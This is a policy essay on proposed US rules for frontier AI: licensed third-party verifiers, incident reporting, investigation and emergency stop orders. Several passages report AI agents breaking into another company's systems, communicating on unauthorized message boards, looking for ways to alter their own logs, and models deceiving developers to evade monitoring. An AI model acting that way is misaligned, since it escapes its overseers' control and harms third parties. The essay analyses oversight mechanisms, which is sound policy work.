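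That is much vaguer than an accident rate. It leaves a private body to decide how much risk of mass death is acceptable in a useful model, which is a political choice as much as a technical one. Twenty advocacy groups raised a related concern in a letter to Senate leaders in September 2026. They wanted the government, not AI companies, to set binding safety standards, and they wanted compulsory, independent audits because companies can limit what they disclose voluntarily. Verifiers could still do the checking under such a system, but officials would first have to define more precisely what to check for.

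### How the FRONTIER Act's procedure would work

To get a licence, an organization would send the new under secretary for AI security a plan describing its tests, how it would keep them up to date, how it would get problems corrected, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The under secretary would have to find that the organization was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise on these decisions.

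Suppose the president signs the July version of the bill on March 1, 2027, and everyone uses all the time the law allows:

- **August 28, 2027.** The licensing rules are due, 180 days after the signing.
- **January 3, 2028.** The under secretary licenses the first verifier with room for a client. The bill sets no deadline for this step, so the date is a guess.
- **January 3, 2029.** Every company already in the top tier must have hired a licensed verifier. It has to give the verifier unredacted records and access to systems and staff, subject to narrow security rules.
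- **July 2, 2029.** The verifier sends its first report to the company and the government at the same time. It has found that too many employees can copy an unreleased model's weights, and it recommends tighter controls. Further reports must follow at least every six months.
- **July 16, 2029.** The company's written reply is due, 14 days after it received the report. The reply explains what the company has done or intends to do.
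- **July 23, 2029.** Within seven more days, the verifier gives the company a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
- **August 1, 2029.** By day 30, the company must send the government a summary that includes the verifier's opinion. It must also publish a redacted copy of the original report.

The first report could therefore arrive 28 months after the law passed. The procedure is reasonably quick after that, and the company cannot hide a bad report from the government because officials receive it on the same day.

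The procedure is weaker when the verifier finds the company's actions inadequate. The U.S. House of Representatives text allows fines of up to $1 million a day for replying late or refusing access, but sets none for rejecting the verifier's advice. The licensing rules must address when corrective action becomes mandatory, but the clause is so short that a company would probably challenge any strict reading. If a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the verifier must refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours for a possible emergency order. Fathom wants the government to have more power to make companies fix problems before they reach that point. Letting the regulator order a correction after a negative opinion would be a simple way to provide that power.

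The under secretary could also demand an extra assessment at any time, for example after a safety incident or to see whether another verifier reaches the same findings. If a verifier concludes that its earlier approval no longer holds, it would have to report this within seven days without being asked.

A verifier would lose its licence if its plan was misleading, if it departed from the plan in a way that damaged its work, if its methods became obsolete or if it was no longer independent. It would also lose the licence if models it had verified had inadequate safeguards, unless it had pointed out the problem and made an adequate recommendation that the company ignored. That exception is fair, but it may encourage verifiers to protect themselves by recording every conceivable doubt, which would make serious warnings harder to spot.

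The bill would protect licensed verifiers almost completely from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. Nobody could sue a verifier for property damage. Injured people and the families of those who died could sue only for wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A court could not find wilful misconduct by a verifier that had followed the rules.

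Some protection is sensible, because a small nonprofit could not insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster. But the fines in this part of the bill apply only to developers, so a careless verifier would risk little beyond losing its licence. Congress could instead allow lawsuits for gross negligence and cap the damages.

### Who hires the verifier

The main weakness of the scheme is that the company being assessed would hire its assessor. The Act requires a very large developer to "retain" a licensed verifier. It does not specify who pays, but retaining a professional firm normally means paying it. For the separate yearly compliance audit, the bill allows the company to pay the auditor but prohibits making payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. But for licensed verifiers, the bill leaves conflicts of interest and funding to the under secretary's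 rules.

The bill does not stop a company from replacing a strict verifier with a more lenient one after a bad report. With perhaps five companies in the top tier, a verifier that lost one client might struggle to find another. It would also have to show that it was independent of the AI industry while earning most of its income from that industry. Under these pressures, even an honest verifier could give its client the benefit of the doubt on close calls.

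### The audit experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required heavily polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013).

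The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system, and the researchers changed several things at once for the rest. They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

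Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when the true figure was 59 percent. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

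The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not show how much each one contributed. The fixed fee was also higher than many plants had been paying, so auditors could do the work properly. Someone copying the system should probably copy all of it rather than assume that random assignment alone would be enough.

The lesson transfers only partly to frontier AI. A second engineer can measure a chimney's true pollution level, but no instrument can measure whether a safety framework is adequate. A second team can still rerun a verifier's tests on the same model, check a sample of the same logs and see whether the first report left anything out. Random assignment is also less useful when there are five companies and a handful of verifiers. Fixed terms, with the regulator choosing the next verifier, would serve much of the same purpose.

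### Company auditors before and after 2002

American accounting is an example of a system in which companies pay their auditors and the government checks the auditors' work. Before 2002, the large accounting firms mostly reviewed one another. In 2000, Enron, an energy company that hid much of its debt, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Within weeks, Deloitte, one of Andersen's competitors, gave Andersen's auditing practice a clean review.

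In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms. The same law stopped auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and gave those companies' independent directors the job of hiring auditors. It also required audit firms to replace the partner in charge of a company's audit every five years.

Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the US. Only some of them faced inspections by the board, because some foreign governments did not let its inspectors in. Auditors who faced inspections were more likely to report serious weaknesses in a client's financial controls and to warn that the client might fail. This comparison is better evidence of the board's effect than comparing audits before and after 2002, because so much else changed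 that year.

Inspection has not made audits reliably good, however. In 2023 the board found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence in 46 percent of the audits inspected. The board chooses riskier audits to inspect, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the board and obtained confidential lists of which of its audits would be inspected. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI verifier should not be able to find out which of its tests the government will repeat.

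### Other ways to choose the checker

Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act would have the government assign evaluators to developers. This is the most important improvement to the verification scheme since July, because a company could no longer choose a lenient evaluator. The final text should also have evaluators paid from a central fund, or a company could still punish a strict one by disputing its bills. A levy on large developers could finance the fund, and the regulator could set the evaluators' fees.

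The history of credit ratings suggests that the AI industry will resist letting someone else choose who checks its work. Companies that issue bonds choose and pay the agencies that rate those bonds, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain complex securities. The final law required a study first, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted an assignment system.

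Anthropic's draft bill would require outside evaluation but would not require evaluators to have a licence. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi describes the draft as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Leaving out licences would avoid the long wait in the example above and make it easier for small research groups to take part. But it would remove the main penalty for poor work and make it easier for a company to hire an evaluator with little relevant experience. A temporary licence for groups that have already published serious assessments would get the system started faster while keeping that penalty.

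The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, AP reported, but the FRONTIER Act would exempt the smallest ones. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, AVERI calls the July bill the strongest federal proposal to date but asks Congress to clarify some of the auditing provisions. The yearly audit and the verifier's assessment might duplicate some work, but they are worth keeping separate because a company can follow its framework perfectly even if the framework is poor.

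Government testers don't depend on the companies for their income, and they can use secret information about foreign hackers or weapons. But the president controls them, and CAISI has stopped publishing its results. CAISI might make the best use of its small staff by repeating a random sample of the private verifiers' tests. Congress would need to give it its own right of access to do this, because under the July bill a private verifier would do even the extra assessments meant to check another verifier's findings.

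### What access changes

Anthropic's experience shows how much an outside review can depend on what the company lets reviewers see. In early 2026 it joined Google, Meta and OpenAI in a pilot by the evaluation group METR. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the danger from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR then reviewed several of Anthropic's own risk reports.

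One of those reviews examined Anthropic's claim that misalignment, meaning models acting against their developer's intentions, posed little risk of catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

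Even that limited access affected METR's conclusions. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review. It removed nothing, but a reviewer that needs permission to publish could be refused next time.

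For a second review in November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied far more information, including a private version of its report and extensive other internal data on how much AI was speeding up its research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Only someone with a good deal of internal data could have challenged the company on that point. However, the two reviews dealt with different risks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of extra access.

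In the November review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, though METR could say whether it had done so and whether the missing material mattered. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR as saying that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. The public therefore knows that important evidence exists but cannot assess it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would at least receive the full report from a licensed verifier.

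Preparing for outside review can also help a company find its own mistakes. Anthropic found the three break-ins it disclosed in July by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of its models' activity. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth break-in, from January. Staff found the set in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

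In October the company went further and gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The METR employees can publish without prior approval, subject to redactions of material such as customer data and model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes this as the highest of three levels. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need permission to publish. OpenAI has promised something similar.

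Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, but it can end METR's access, while a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. The other companies that signed the September accord can also give their own auditors much less access. A statute could make employee-level access the standard for the largest developers and protect employees who tell reviewers things their managers would rather not disclose.

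### Are there enough qualified verifiers?

Very few organizations have assessed a frontier developer from the inside. METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and SecureBio have relevant experience, but they are small, and some specialize in one kind of risk. The companies in the September accord have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, so demand is growing well before any licensing system could exist.

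In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed METR's new access but said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Krell expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. This seems right, although six people can still do valuable work if they choose a few important questions and say clearly what they did not examine.

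Large consulting firms could supply more staff, but they bring conflicts of interest. Anthropic has named Accenture as one of its evaluators. In December 2025 Accenture announced a partnership with Anthropic that included training about 30,000 Accenture employees to use Claude. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), an evaluator should not hold shares in the company it assesses or depend on it financially. A licensing official would have to decide whether an evaluator with a business relationship of that size could count as independent, and how to treat evaluators whose staff used to work for the companies they assess.

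The FRONTIER Act makes some allowance for the shortage. Verifiers could subcontract specialized work, such as testing whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, but would remain responsible for the results. GAO would report to Congress every year on how many verifiers there were, whether they could meet demand and what threatened their independence.

But the deadline for hiring a verifier has a flawed starting point. Top-tier companies have one year from when the government licenses the first verifier with room for a client. The duty never begins if nobody qualifies. If one small verifier does, the year starts for every company in the tier, even though that verifier might have room for only one of them.

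A shortage of verifiers would also make it harder to punish bad work. If only two were licensed, revoking one licence could leave several developers with no one to assess them, so the under secretary would be tempted to overlook problems. Prosecutors faced a similar choice with KPMG in 2005, three years after Andersen's collapse left only four very large accounting firms. They settled a criminal case over illegal tax shelters without seeking a conviction, partly because they feared destroying another firm. A trained team at CAISI, ready to take over an assessment for a few months, would make the threat to revoke a licence more believable.

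## Reporting incidents, investigating them and ordering a stop

A licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act could go six months between reports, but a frontier model can get out of control in an afternoon. Officials need to hear about an incident quickly, someone has to find out why it happened, and someone must be able to halt the model if it is still dangerous. In aviation, separate agencies do these jobs. NASA collects confidential reports of mistakes, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounds aircraft. The jobs are separated mainly because pilots and engineers speak more freely to people who cannot punish them. The main AI bills in Congress would give at least two of these jobs to a single department.

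### What companies would have to report

The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of the model
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

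Most of these incidents can happen without hurting anyone. Requiring reports of them is sensible, because a regulator that heard only about catastrophes would learn nothing from reports until the first one happened.

Another House bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would cover harm at a much lower level. Moran's separate House bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would also make companies report dangerous abilities that a model has never used, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

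| Bill | What counts | Deadline | Who gets the report | Who else hears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Stolen weights, loss of control, deception of the developer, catastrophic harm | 72 hours; 24 hours to law enforcement if lives are at imminent risk | Commerce | State attorneys general who opt in; Congress gets yearly totals |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Resisting shutdown, hiding from monitoring, loss of control, 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | 15 days | Homeland Security | Congress, if the department issues an order |
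| AI Incident Reporting Act | Evading oversight, stolen weights, dangerous abilities | 7 days | Commerce | Congressional leaders within 48 hours in the worst cases |

The bills also differ on events during testing. The AI Kill Switch Act leaves out anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The FRONTIER Act has a narrower exception, which excludes deception only if the test was designed to provoke it, so a model tricking its developer during an ordinary hacking test would still count. The narrower exception is better, because companies try out their most capable models in tests, often with some safeguards off.

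The FRONTIER Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they learn enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. A company that monitors its models badly therefore gets more time than one that monitors them well. Congress could remove that advantage by starting the 72 hours when a reasonably careful developer would have noticed the incident. A 72-hour report will often be incomplete or partly wrong, but the FRONTIER Act lets developers amend it, and Moran's bill allows a short first report with details to follow.

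Leaving an agency to define which incidents must be reported could delay the whole system. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks, and left the cybersecurity agency to decide which attacks counted. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that four years later the definition still wasn't settled. The FRONTIER Act avoids most of this problem by listing the incidents in the statute, although it doesn't define loss of control.

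**Confidentiality** is a harder choice. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the bill, said the July break-in by OpenAI's agents was the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". But under the bill, only officials who need to know could read a report, and Congress would get anonymized totals once a year, starting in January 2028. Early secrecy is reasonable, because a report may describe a weakness the company hasn't fixed. A fair compromise would be to publish an account of each incident after 90 days, without the details an attacker could use.

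### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The FAA set up a voluntary reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA took over in 1976 and has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System ever since.

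Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send NASA an account of anything that seemed unsafe. NASA's analysts may call the reporter with questions before removing the name and other identifying details. A pilot who files within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. NASA sends alerts about urgent hazards to the FAA, airports and manufacturers, and publishes the anonymous accounts in a searchable public database.

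NASA has received more than two million reports, including about 100,000 a year in recent years. So many people would be unlikely to keep reporting if they thought their reports would be used against them. It is much harder to measure how many accidents the system has prevented. People choose what to report, so an increase in reports about one hazard might mean only that pilots have started talking about it.

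Collecting reports also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash in October 2018, American pilots reported that the aircraft had unexpectedly pitched down, though probably because of a different fault, and that its manual lacked detail. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying until after the second crash in March 2019. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found that 85 very close encounters between helicopters and airliners had been recorded there in just over three years.

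A voluntary reporting system that depends on employers joining can leave many workers unprotected, as happened on US railways. NASA also handles confidential reports for railways, but workers are protected from discipline only if their railway has enrolled. The largest freight railways promised to join after a toxic derailment in Ohio in February 2023. A year later only two had done so, each for a small part of its workforce. A 2026 bill would require Amtrak and all the largest freight railways to enrol, according to *House members introduce rail safety bill* (2026).

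For frontier AI, voluntary reporting would work best alongside compulsory reporting, as in aviation. Companies would have to report serious incidents, and employees could report near misses that their managers had overlooked or played down. The FRONTIER Act partly provides for this by letting any member of the public send the under secretary a confidential report. But the under secretary would not have to read it, and the bill has no clause protecting an employee from being fired for sending it. The report would also go to the office that regulates the employer, and state attorneys general who could sue the employer might get a copy.

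Sending incident reports to a neutral body would solve part of the problem. NASA could plausibly receive them if it had AI specialists on staff. Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation, because a description of an unusual test might identify the company and the team. Protecting AI researchers from dismissal therefore matters more than removing their names from reports.

### Finding causes without assigning blame

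The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and selected accidents in other kinds of transport. It has no power to fine a company or change a rule, and lawyers cannot use its conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. It can issue subpoenas, take possession of wreckage and recorders, and ask manufacturers and airlines, whose engineers know the equipment best, to help establish the facts, but its own staff write the analysis.

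At the end of an investigation, the NTSB states the probable cause and recommends changes. If a recommendation goes to the Transportation Department, which includes the FAA, the department must reply within 90 days and explain any refusal. The NTSB has issued more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967, and by its own count recipients have taken acceptable action on more than 80 percent. That rate is high for a body that cannot compel anyone to act. However, it includes changes that took many years, and the NTSB may avoid recommending things that nobody would accept.

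Private companies don't have to respond to recommendations from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). In September 2017, after a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, the NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to restrict driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. The other five replied, but in February 2020 the NTSB's chairman said that Tesla had still not responded after 881 days. An AI investigator would send most of its recommendations to companies, so its statute should require them to respond.

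Investigations are slow, and the NTSB took about a year to finish its work on the Reagan airport collision. Members of Congress then wrote a bill to address its recommendations, as described in the House Armed Services Committee's *Aviation Safety Bill to Address Factors in DCA Crash*. But within six weeks of the crash, the NTSB had already urged the FAA to keep helicopters away from the airport when certain runways were in use. An AI investigator would need the same freedom to publish urgent findings early, because a developer may have replaced the model long before the final report.

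#### The Cyber Safety Review Board

Computing briefly had a similar body. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up the following year with officials and private security experts as members. It reviewed major cyber incidents and made recommendations, but it had no subpoena power and depended on companies to cooperate.

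Its report of April 2024 shows how much such a body can still achieve. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary. The board found that a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft had allowed the intrusion, and called the company's security culture inadequate. Microsoft had published a theory of how the hackers got the key. It later realized that it lacked evidence for the theory, but corrected the statement only after the board had asked about it repeatedly. Microsoft later tied part of its executives' pay to security.

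The board also had weaknesses that an AI version would share. Its deputy chair worked for Google and had to withdraw from the review of Microsoft, a competitor. People who understand frontier models are even more likely to have ties to one of the few companies that make them. The board was also not established by statute. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks, leaving the review unfinished.

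#### An investigator for AI

None of the main AI bills would create an equivalent of the NTSB. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed adding AI to existing plans for responding to cyber incidents, which is useful but doesn't provide an independent investigator. The AI Kill Switch Act comes closer, because it would let Homeland Security question people under oath, demand documents and investigate outside the United States. But the department could use its findings to fine the company up to $2 million a day, so employees would have good reason to say as little as possible. The House's new AI caucus would, according to Lau and colleagues, rely on its members' contacts in industry and intelligence, which would be much weaker evidence than logs.

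For now, the company involved in an incident decides who investigates it. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research and chose the security firm CrowdStrike to check its account of the July break-in, according to updates to its disclosure (OpenAI, 2026). Their work was valuable, but *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) still listed things that OpenAI had not disclosed.

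A small permanent office with a few dozen staff could do better if it had a right of access to logs, models and employees. It would need a statute, separation from the office that imposes penalties, and a public reply to every recommendation within 90 days. Evidence would also need protection. After an aircraft accident, the airline must preserve the wreckage and recorders until investigators take over. The AI Kill Switch Act would make a company preserve a model's weights and activity records only after the government issued an order. Congress should make that duty start when an incident occurs, because companies routinely delete logs, and some of OpenAI's agents looked for ways to alter theirs.

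### How the FRONTIER Act would stop a model

Investigations explain incidents afterwards, but a model that is about to cause a disaster needs a faster response. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could issue an emergency order against an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could apply to all or part of a model's development or use, for example by blocking one group of users or requiring a missing safeguard.

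The secretary could first issue a **provisional order** based on a preliminary judgement. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger was too urgent. After receiving the order, the company would have 10 days to request a hearing. The secretary would then have 30 days to hold the hearing and decide, and would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. The provisional order would lapse within 45 days of the company receiving it. If both sides used all their time, the decision would come on day 40, leaving the secretary five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed.

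A final order would need a written finding that sets out the facts and reasons. It would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it any number of times, each time with a new finding based on current facts. Every order would have to state the conditions for ending it. If the company met them, the secretary would have to lift the order, and would have 14 days to answer a request to do so.

Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation could carry up to ten years in prison. The order would also cover modified versions of the model, so renaming or lightly retraining it would not avoid the order.

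The procedure has at least three flaws that Congress could fix without weakening the power itself.

A company could challenge a final order in federal court in Washington, where a judge could overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Before the final order, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional one. Banking law is fairer on this point, because a bank that receives a temporary order to stop a dangerous practice has ten days to ask a federal court to suspend it.

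The public might not hear about a provisional order. Congress would get a copy within three days, but the secretary would have to publish only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order. A secretary who forced a company into a private deal during the first 45 days might therefore never have to explain it publicly.

The definition of the danger is also muddled. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of severe harm. On a literal reading, a risk that exists today could count as imminent even if the disaster was ten years away. A court might give "imminent" its ordinary meaning instead, but neither the company nor the secretary could be sure. The bill should state how soon the harm must be likely to occur.

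### Other ways to order a stop

Anthropic's draft bill would require the government to persuade a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it. This protects a company from an official acting on a president's grudge. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, but would have to assess unfamiliar technical evidence in that time, perhaps including secret intelligence. Congress could let the secretary act alone for a week or two and require a judge's approval for anything longer.

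Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security could issue an order only after an incident had occurred, even if testers had already found that a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The bill is better at making a stop work in practice. Companies would have to maintain the technical means to cut off users, halt a model or shut it down, and the rules could include intermediate steps such as slowing the model or switching customers to an older version. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force, and the request would fail if the department didn't answer within five days. The order would have no expiry date, though the company could ask a federal appeals court to review it. Ignoring the order could cost the company $20 million a day.

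Trahan's November revision would add corrective orders, which the regulator could use before a danger became imminent. This is probably the most useful addition, because the regulator could respond to a critical audit report without waiting for an emergency. If a verifier found that agents could reach the internet from a test environment, the regulator could make the company fix the isolation before the next test, without having to argue that 50 deaths were imminent. Corrective orders could also require less evidence, since a repair costs a company far less than a shutdown. The SAFE AI Act is still an outline, so its sponsors could include both powers when they write the bill.

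A stop order will not work once a model's weights have been stolen or published, because officials can stop the developer but not everyone else who has a copy. Acting late is therefore especially damaging when a model has weak security.

### Wrongful stops and late ones

The best evidence on wrongful stops is the US government's June 2026 order to Anthropic. Anthropic gives its side in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, it received a directive barring foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using two models. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern. To comply, Anthropic had to shut the models off for every customer, so a limited order became a complete stop. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed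 the Commerce Department sent the directive.

Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a method of bypassing one model's safeguards. It said the method had exposed only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30 after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, as The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). An outsider cannot judge from these accounts whether the stop was justified. The FRONTIER Act would at least have made the secretary tell Anthropic what the danger was and what would end the order.

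However, the Act might not prevent a repeat. Its emergency order would be the only way to stop a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, but an administration could still use export controls by giving a different reason, such as keeping advanced technology from foreigners. A company would then have to prove in court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

Which error is worse depends on how likely and how severe the disaster is. Suppose a shutdown costs a company and its customers $20 million a day, or $900 million over the 45 days of a provisional order. If the shutdown removes a 1 percent chance of a $100 billion disaster, it prevents an expected loss of $1 billion, slightly more than it costs. If it removes a 10 percent chance of a $1 billion disaster, it prevents an expected loss of only $100 million, far less than it costs. Both disasters could qualify under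 the FRONTIER Act, depending on the type of damage, so the secretary should have to weigh how severe the harm could be as well as whether it meets the statutory threshold.

The harm a stop does to the public also depends on what the government stops. Hospitals, banks and security teams may rely on a released model, and foreign governments notice when Washington can turn one off. Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked American diplomats to counter talk of a "kill switch" on US technology, according to a Reuters report cited in Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Halting an internal test mostly delays the company's research. Officials can therefore reasonably act on weaker evidence before a model has customers, which is also when a stop is most likely to keep it contained.

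### The July 2026 incident under these rules

If the FRONTIER Act's reporting rules had been in force, the break-in at Hugging Face would have gone roughly as follows:

- **May to early July.** OpenAI's own technical report, published by OpenAI in August, lists warning signs from this period. The company would have had to decide whether agents using unauthorized message boards meant that it had lost control, or that they were deceiving it in a way that raised catastrophic risk. It could plausibly have decided that neither was true and reported nothing.
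- **July 9 to 13.** The main events took place on these dates, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI did not yet know that its models had attacked another company, so the 72-hour clock had probably not started.
- **July 16.** Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken in, in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted. It could also have sent the under secretary a confidential report. An alert official might then have called the few companies with models that capable.
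- **July 19 and 20.** OpenAI identified an attack on its own systems on July 19, and realized the next day that the Hugging Face breach was part of the same incident, according to the timeline in Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Its report would have been due on July 22 or 23, depending on which discovery started the clock.
- **July 21.** OpenAI told the public, one or two days before that deadline.

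The Act would therefore not have brought the news much sooner. Its main benefit would have been to make disclosure compulsory and require follow-up information. The seven-day deadline in Moran's bill would have fallen on July 26 or 27, and the 15-day deadline in the AI Kill Switch Act on August 3 or 4, if those bills covered the incident at all.

It is uncertain whether any of the three bills would have covered the break-in. The FRONTIER Act requires that a model took more than 10^26 operations to train. The break-in was driven mainly by an internal research model, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but that comparison doesn't establish whether the model met the threshold. Moran's bill would apply only if Commerce had designated the model. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security could have argued that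 a test stops being structured when the agents leave it. The bill's limit to systems offered to outside customers would have been harder to overcome, because the model was internal.

Hugging Face had already contained the attack before anyone could have ordered a stop. The commerce secretary might still have tried to halt further tests. A provisional order on July 21 could have lasted until September 4, long enough for officials to read the reports that OpenAI and its outside reviewers published on August 26. But the secretary would have had to show an imminent catastrophic risk. An unsupervised cyberattack is the kind of conduct the Act covers, but the damage at Hugging Face was far below the Act's threshold. Anthropic's draft would have required similar proof in court.

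A corrective order would have suited this case much better. Kelley reported that after the incident, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted the FRONTIER Act to include rules on containing models. With such rules and a duty to report near misses, the regulator could have learned about the message boards in May and ordered OpenAI to isolate its tests properly before July. OpenAI would have had to recognize the warning and the regulator would have had to understand it, but these bills offered no other realistic chance of preventing the break-in.

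## Running public comment on AI rules

A rule requiring developers to isolate their test environments would normally have to go through notice-and-comment rulemaking before it took effect. The July version of the FRONTIER Act requires this procedure for every regulation under it. The procedure lets outsiders point out mistakes while the regulator can still fix them, and a court can later check whether the regulator addressed their comments. But the procedure is slow, and the Act allows only 180 days for three sets of rules.

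### From proposal to court

Suppose the regulator wants developers to run hacking tests only on computers with no internet connection. It publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, citing its legal authority and describing the proposed rule. Courts also expect it to disclose the main studies and data behind the proposal so people can challenge them. The proposal, the evidence and the comments go into a docket, a public file usually posted on Regulations.gov.

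Anyone can comment, including companies, foreigners and people who give no name. The law sets no minimum comment period, but a 1993 executive order recommends at least 60 days for most proposals.

The regulator has to answer "significant" comments, which raise points that would be a reason to change the rule if true. For example, a security firm might send results showing that tests on isolated computers miss an important kind of attack. The regulator would then have to dispute the results, change the rule or explain why isolation is worth missing those attacks. If 50,000 people sent a form letter saying the rule would help China, the regulator could answer them all in one paragraph. The number of comments has little legal weight, though it may worry politicians.

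The regulator publishes the final rule with its answers to the comments. If the final rule differs so much from the proposal that nobody could have anticipated it, the regulator has to propose the rule again. According to GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a rule generally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, or at least 60 days if it is a major rule, usually one that affects the economy by at least $100 million a year.

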